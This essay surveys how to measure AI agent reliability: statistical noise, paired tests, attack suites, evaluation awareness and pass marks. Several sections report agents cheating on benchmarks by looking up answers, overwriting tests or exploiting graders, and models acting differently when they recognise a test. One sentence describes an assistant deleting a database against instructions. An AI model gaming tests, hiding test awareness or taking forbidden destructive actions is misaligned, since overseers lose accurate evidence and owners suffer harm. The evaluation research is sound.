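In the 60,000 programming runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, scores from repeated passes through the same 500 tasks with an identical setup had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. At a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single passes has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so an improvement from 31% to 33%, measured with one pass each, could easily be luck.

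They calculate how many passes a tester needs to detect a real improvement of Δ points 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

passes per agent = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between passes. With σ at 1.5, a two-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36, which is 18,000 runs for each agent.

Those numbers are for the same 500 tasks. One of the models, Devstral-2, passed 63.5% of them in the researchers' own simple harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. This implies that W is 500 × 0.011² = 0.06 and B is about 0.17, so even with unlimited runs on these tasks, the estimate of its success rate on similar tasks would have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

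*ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark from the makers of the OpenClaw harness, audits the same problem in 1,080 runs. Each model attempts each of the 40 tasks three times, and each attempt gets a graded score rather than a pass or fail. For every task, the audit compares the variance between repeated runs of one model with the variance between the models' average scores. Run-to-run noise made up 47.3% of the total variance and differences between models 52.7%. On 21 of the 40 tasks, the noise was at least as large as the differences between models.

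The true share of noise is probably higher. An average of three runs still contains a third of the run-to-run variance, so some of the apparent difference between models is also noise. Removing that noise would lower the share due to models to roughly 44%. However, these shares are for a typical single task, and noise largely cancels when a tester averages over 40 tasks.

OpenClaw responded by publishing a core set of 19 tasks and holding back the rest, which included nine with mostly noisy results. Dropping noisy tasks helps to rank models, but it is a questionable way to measure reliability, because a reliability test should keep tasks on which agents succeed only sometimes. OpenClaw says its noisy tasks have either faulty checks or ambiguous instructions, which would be a better reason to drop them. It also chose the 19 tasks to reproduce a reference ranking of eight models, so their agreement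 with that ranking is not independent evidence for it. When OpenClaw instead gave more weight to the tasks that best separated the models, GPT-5.4 fell from third place to seventh.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Testers can remove much of the uncertainty from a comparison by giving both versions of an agent the same tasks. Suppose the shop runs its old refund agent and a new one once each on the same 200 requests. The old one passes 160 (80%) and the new one 170 (85%). From these totals alone, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 3.8 points, so the 5-point gain could be chance.

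The task-by-task results contain more information:

| | New agent passes | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 156 | 4 |
| Old agent fails | 14 | 26 |

The 182 requests on which the agents agree don't help decide which is better. Of the 18 on which they differ, the new agent won 14. If the two were equally good, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only 3% of the time. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the pairs, is 2.1 points instead of 3.8. If the totals were the same but the new agent had won 30 and lost 20, the result would not be convincing, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

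Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions. The benefit is larger when both models tend to do badly on the same questions. For example, if their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran their computer-use agents three times on each task and compared the results with two tests. McNemar's test counts the tasks that start or stop passing all three runs, and compares the gains with the losses, like the coin tosses above. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the change in the number of passes on each task, so it also counts a task that goes from one pass in three to two. When the researchers clarified the instructions, the number of tasks that Kimi 2.5 solved in all three runs rose by only nine, which could be chance. But the average number of passes per task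 rose by 0.14, which was significant, so the agent had improved on tasks that it still didn't solve every time.

A paired result may also apply only to the tasks in the test. Milletarì and Kundu report that extra training raised Qwen3.8-27B's success on bank-support tasks by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Their other figures imply that random variation between runs would by itself produce a standard error of that size. The gain on those 104 tasks is therefore very clear, but the standard error doesn't include how much the gain would vary on other bank-support tasks.

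### What an interval on an attack suite covers

Attack suites contain fewer independent tests than cases. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group of related ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. AgentDojo's 949 cases use 35 attackers' goals, or about 27 cases per goal. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 949 cases are equivalent to about 260 independent ones, and an agent that passed them all would have an upper limit on its failure rate of 1.1% rather than 0.3%. If every case with the same goal had the same result, there would be only 35 independent tests and the limit would be 8%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

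An adaptive attacker's attempts are even less independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole search as one trial, however many attempts it contains. One search can still be strong evidence. If a search breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones, one failed search cuts the odds that the agent is weak by a factor of nine. If it breaks 85% of strong agents instead, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failed search, the tester has to know how often the search breaks an agent with a known weakness and how often it breaks an acceptable one. The shop could measure the first rate by switching off its filter and letting the same attacker try again.

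Repeating the same attacks doesn't show how often new ones would succeed. Suppose the shop replays its five saved delivery notes 600 times each and never pays for the toaster. After 3,000 clean runs, it can say that those five notes succeed, on average, less than 0.1% of the time. But it has tried only five notes. Even if they were a random sample of everything a dishonest courier might write, five failed notes would be compatible with up to 45% of such notes working. They are not a random sample, because the shop can save only notes that somebody has already thought of, so the 0.1% figure puts no limit on how often a new kind of note would succeed.

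## The inference from pass rates to reliability

Suppose the shop finds that its refund agent gives consistent results and passes 98% of adversarial tests, and concludes that the agent is reliable. These two measures don't include the success rate on ordinary requests, so an agent that refused every refund would also look reliable. Even if that rate is high, the conclusion depends on five assumptions: the tests resemble actual use, the agent behaves in use as it does under test, the tested agent is the one in service, all failures are equally bad, and consistency is desirable.

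### Tests that sample use and tests that hunt for failures

Testers choose adversarial cases because they are likely to cause failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this approach debug testing, since its purpose is to find faults so that developers can remove them. In operational testing, testers instead draw inputs at random from the operational profile, which lets them estimate how often the program will fail in service. Debug testing reveals faults but doesn't measure how often users will encounter them.

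In one of their examples, a program has six faults. One makes it fail on 1% of the inputs it meets in use, and the other five on 0.1% each, so it fails 1.5% of the time. The developers want to reduce this to 1% and can run only six tests, fixing any faults they find. They can reach the target only by finding either the large fault or all five small ones. A debug tester with a 50% chance of finding each small fault finds at least one fault 97% of the time, but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time. Six tests drawn from actual use find a fault 8.7% of the time and reach the target 5.8% of the time. Debug testing does better on average, leaving a failure rate of 1.24% compared with 1.44%, and a tester who was certain to find the small faults would always reach the target. But the number of faults a tester finds is a poor guide to how reliable the program will be afterwards.

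Pass rates on hand-picked suites can mislead in the same way. Suppose 95% of the shop's requests are plain returns, 4% are complicated (such as orders paid for partly with a gift card), and 1% are attempts at fraud. The shop tests agent A on a harsh suite of half complicated requests and half fraud attempts, and agent B on a mild suite of plain returns.

| | Share of requests | Agent A | Agent B |
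|---|---|---|---|
| Plain returns | 95% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Complicated requests | 4% | 80% | 60% |
| Attempted fraud | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Score on its own suite | | 70% | 99% |
| Success over all requests | | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Agent A scores 70% and agent B 99%, but out of 10,000 requests A gets 139 wrong and B gets 335 wrong.

The shop can count plain and complicated requests in its records and weight its test results to match. Weighting for fraud is harder, because attackers react to the agent. If word spread that agent B falls for four out of five fraud attempts, fraud might grow from 1% of requests to 10%, and B's overall success rate would drop to about 89.5%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a related point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no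 way to convert a figure measured in one environment into one for another.

One answer is to build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT. They cut real conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After the release, they compared these counts with the model's behaviour in real use. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For the same kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time.

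The method was less good at predicting how often each misbehaviour would occur. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming the same rates as the previous model. It put one misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the true figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service, including tools whose state is hard to reproduce. Agents use tools much more than chat does, so forecasts for agents may be worse. The shop could still draw its tests from last month's customer messages, which would be much better than using requests its staff made up.

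### How much reliability a test can establish

Even a perfect sample of real use supports only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, judged by someone with no earlier opinion of it. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so it has an even chance of failing before its running time has doubled. Nearly the same formula holds for requests. If the refund agent passes 10,000 tests drawn from actual use and then handles 1,000 requests a day, it has an even chance of making an error within ten days and a 2.7% chance of getting through a year without one.

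A developer's good record on earlier products adds less confidence than one might expect. If its last five agents all met the required standard, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%, chance of meeting it. The formula assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

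The problem is much worse for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met the requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 16 days.

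Refund agents are closer to this exception than to aircraft, because the shop can run thousands of copies at once. The 30,000 clean runs needed to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests would be expensive but possible. As Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to check the results. A grader that wrongly failed one good run in 1,000 would make the claim impossible to confirm.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In the test records Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

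An attacker or a clever tester may find in an afternoon a fault that random sampling would take centuries to find, which is the best argument for hunting failures. Frankl and colleagues accept that debug testing may achieve reliability that operational testing can't, but say it can't demonstrate that reliability, because the tester might have looked in the wrong places.

### Whether the agent behaves the same way in use

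Those calculations assume that a program treats a test like any other input. A language model may not, since test requests often look like tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models on benchmark questions and on real chats. When given one prompt of each kind, a simple score computed from that activity identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this may reflect other differences between benchmark questions and chats. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no hint that the model had recognised a test, so testers who look only for such hints may miss cases where it had.

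It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell sharply in almost every model when the prompt stated that it was part of an evaluation. This suggests that the models had not already assumed they were in a test, since the statement would then have made no difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed earlier findings. In some experiments, changing models' internal sense of being tested made some models behave more safely and others less safely. In others, adding or removing remarks about tests in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

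A tester therefore can't correct for a model's recognition of tests by subtracting a few points from its score. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often on being tested. Tests drawn from real use reduce the problem. In the OpenAI study, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often on replayed conversations as in live service, and much more often on conventional tests.

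Agents can also pass tests by finding the answers. NIST reports that another evaluator, Scale AI, found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found a smaller effect in Cybench, a set of security exercises, where 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or on overwriting the tests. A company that writes its own tests and keeps them private can avoid most such leaks.

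An agent may also exploit the grader. If the shop left the correct final database in a folder that the refund agent could read, the agent could copy it and pass without applying the refund policy. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated tool that searched ten popular agent benchmarks for such flaws. The tool found 219, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four of the benchmarks.

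That measures what an agent could do if it set out to cheat. Estimates of how often agents do so unprompted range widely:

| Test | Opportunity to cheat | How often agents tried |
|---|---|---|
| *CheatBench* | Planted clues that lead to forbidden material | 11% to 78%, depending on the agent |
| *BAITBENCH* | Planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks | 57.1% of runs |
| *OWE-Bench* | Whatever arose during long engineering tasks | 1.3% of runs |

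*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine agents tasks they were supposed to do themselves, such as working out where a photograph was taken, and left a file containing the answer within reach. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less often. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), instructions that stressed valid methods lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), language models read all 2,912 runs and people checked each case the models flagged. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code.

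*CheatBench* and *BAITBENCH* are designed to find failures, so their rates are weak evidence of how much cheating inflates scores on an ordinary benchmark. The *OWE-Bench* rate is better evidence, but that benchmark's grader is well protected. A low rate also doesn't prove that an agent is honest, because, as Phan and colleagues note, it shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

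*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When staff asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for checking. The institute reads the records of its published tests by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't raised the scores. With that kind of review, a protected grader and no open internet access, a tester can make a reasonable case that the agent passed without cheating.

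### Whether the tested agent is the one in service

A score applies to a particular combination of model, harness and tools, which testers sometimes change on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what they can do. The results may make a model look more dangerous than the product that customers use. A developer's attack results may make a product look safer than the version a buyer runs if they include extra safeguards that the buyer doesn't install.

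Evidence from one version may not hold for the next, so Pan and colleagues want developers to record every change and retest whatever it affects. This applies even to repairs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume repairs work, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much harm that fault can do. Developers can regain confidence in the program only after it has run for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

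Full retesting after each change may cost too much for a company that changes its agent every week. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a cheaper routine for a commercial agent, whose developers run fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions with a balanced mix of difficulty. The subsets also worked for five other families of agents without adjustment, but the paper recommends recalibrating them after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution system. Such a subset can track the overall pass rate, but it will often omit a rare case that an update has broken.

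Some agents change without anyone updating them, because they keep memories or learn from their work. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version. If the refund agent remembered past conversations, a few persuasive customers could gradually change how it applied the policy. Tests that start every run from a fresh state would never show this.

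### One rare failure against many small ones

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose agent C wrongly refuses 2% of refunds, and each refusal costs the shop $5 in staff time to correct. Over 10,000 requests, its 200 failures cost $1,000. Agent D fails only ten times in 10,000 requests. Nine of those failures are wrong refusals, but the tenth pays a customer $4,000 instead of $40, so together they cost 9 × $5 + $3,960 = $4,005. Agent D has the better pass rate, 99.9% compared with 98%, but its failures cost the shop four times as much. If the $4,000 error happens on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests will miss it about nine times out of ten.

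Frankl and colleagues also leave the consequences of failure out of their calculations, but suggest that testers could apply the same methods to each level of severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues score severity in their measure of safety,

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those runs),

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%. Few owners would consider these equally safe if the severe violation was deleting the company's database, as Replit's programming assistant once did despite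 instructions not to.

Reporting the rate for each level of severity avoids this problem, but detecting rare, severe failures then requires very large tests or a deliberate search. The shop can also prevent some of these failures. If the payment software blocks any refund larger than the price of the order, for example, agent D can't pay out $4,000.

### Whether consistency is desirable

Consistency is useful only when the response is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, a post about their research, that a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. Safety engineers have good reason to value this consistency, because shutting down is the right response. When an agent's response is wrong, consistency repeats the error for every customer who meets the same conditions, whereas an agent that errs at random on one run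 in ten fails only about one customer in ten. As with the steady refund agent, repeating the request doesn't reveal a consistent error.

The shop might try to catch shared errors by taking a vote among three agents built on different models. This helps less if the models tend to fail on the same requests. In their 1991 conference paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that each fail once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. If the errors are not independent, the true rate could be hundreds of thousands of times higher.

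Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the others are more likely to fail too. Suppose each of the three refund agents is wrong on 10% of requests. If all requests are equally hard and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose one request in ten is hard, and each agent is wrong on 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the others, with errors independent within each group. Each agent is still wrong on 10% overall, but the majority is wrong on 6.4%. Agents built on the same model are likely to share even more errors, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together.

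A consistent agent's test results, good or bad, predict its next run on the same task better than an erratic agent's do. Consistent errors are also easier to find and guard against.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before reliability stopped being a concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this, and expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They are answering the objection that consistency won't matter once agents are accurate enough, because the owner of an agent that is right 99% of the time might accept errors on the remaining 1%, however unpredictable they are.

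The objection's arithmetic is correct, because very accurate agents have little room to be inconsistent. Under the Princeton formula, an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 for outcome consistency, and one with 99.9% accuracy must score at least 0.996. But small error rates still matter at scale. At 1,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy means ten errors a day, and 99.999% means one error every 100 days. Ten a day may be tolerable if staff approve each refund and can catch the errors, but not if the agent pays customers directly. It is hard to judge from benchmarks whether agents will reach the higher figures. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% on ShellBench, but the tasks are difficult, so the score is little evidence of its accuracy on routine ones.

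### Whether resisting attacks is part of reliability

Researchers disagree on whether an adversarial pass rate measures reliability. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of reliability. Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability must state the adversarial conditions the system is expected to face. They also treat hostile inputs as a kind of accelerated testing, in which engineers expose a product to unusual stress to make failures appear sooner.

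The case for leaving attacks out of reliability measures is that reliability is a probability under stated conditions, and attacks have no natural frequency. Customers don't make more typing errors because the agent handles them badly, but an attack that works attracts more attackers. The case for including attacks is that any agent that reads messages from strangers will receive some hostile ones. If the refund agent pays a dishonest courier, it has failed at its job, whether or not engineers call this a security problem. Rabanser and colleagues mention prompt injection among the weaknesses that researchers tend to study separately rather than as part of a broader idea of robustness.

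Much of the disagreement goes away if the claim includes what the attacker can do. "Resists a courier who can edit delivery notes and has 50 attempts" and "works when customers misspell words" both describe conditions under which testers can measure the agent. But the shop shouldn't combine the two results into one figure unless it can say how often attacks occur. The 98% in the usual argument is the share of the tester's chosen attacks that the agent resisted, so it doesn't mean the agent will serve 98% of customers correctly.

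### What pass rates are good for

Pass rates are better at disproving claims than at proving them. If a vendor says that its agent handles 99.9% of the shop's requests correctly, and the agent gets three wrong in 100 drawn at random, the claim is almost certainly false. An agent that met the claim would get three or more wrong in only about one in 6,700 such tests. To disprove a claim that the agent never refunds an item against the policy, the tester doesn't need a representative sample, because one successful attack is enough if it could happen in service.

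Pass rates are also good for detecting regressions, or losses of performance after an update. If the shop runs the same suite on the old and new versions, any mismatch between the suite and real use affects both scores. A fall from 95% to 88% is a reason to investigate, even if neither figure matches the success rate in service. The comparison covers only the kinds of request in the suite, so a steady score doesn't rule out a new fault elsewhere.

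A company may also use a pass rate to decide whether to put an agent into service. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to full use, much as aircraft systems must pass certification. They warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies might treat a good score as sufficient reason to release an agent. "Must pass 98% of tests" leaves most of the decision open. A usable pass mark for the refund agent might state:

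| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong amount, a refund against the policy, or a payment without an identity check |
| Where the tests come from | 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's customers, one run each |
| How many failures to allow | At most 20, with no overpayment above $100 |
| What attackers can do | Plant delivery notes in 20 orders, with 50 attempts on each and revisions after every failure |
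| How many attacks may succeed | None |
| Which system the result covers | The exact model, harness, instructions, tools and filters in service |
| When to test again | After any change to that system, and at least every three months |

If an agent fails at most 20 of 3,000 runs, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. If none of the runs produces a large overpayment, the shop can also claim that these happen on fewer than one request in 1,000. The limit of 20 failures is strict, because an agent with a true failure rate of 0.8% would exceed it about three times in four, even though its rate is below 1%. To reject fewer good agents, the shop would have to run more tests.

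Legal requirements can be much less specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no pass mark of its own, but developers will have to state their systems' accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

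Article 15 covers both ordinary errors and attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses, but it deals with the attacks under cybersecurity. It also uses "consistently" in a different sense from result consistency. An erratic agent that was right on 90% of runs every month would have steady accuracy, even though two customers with identical requests might get different answers. Ruling that out would require an additional limit on disagreement between repeated runs.
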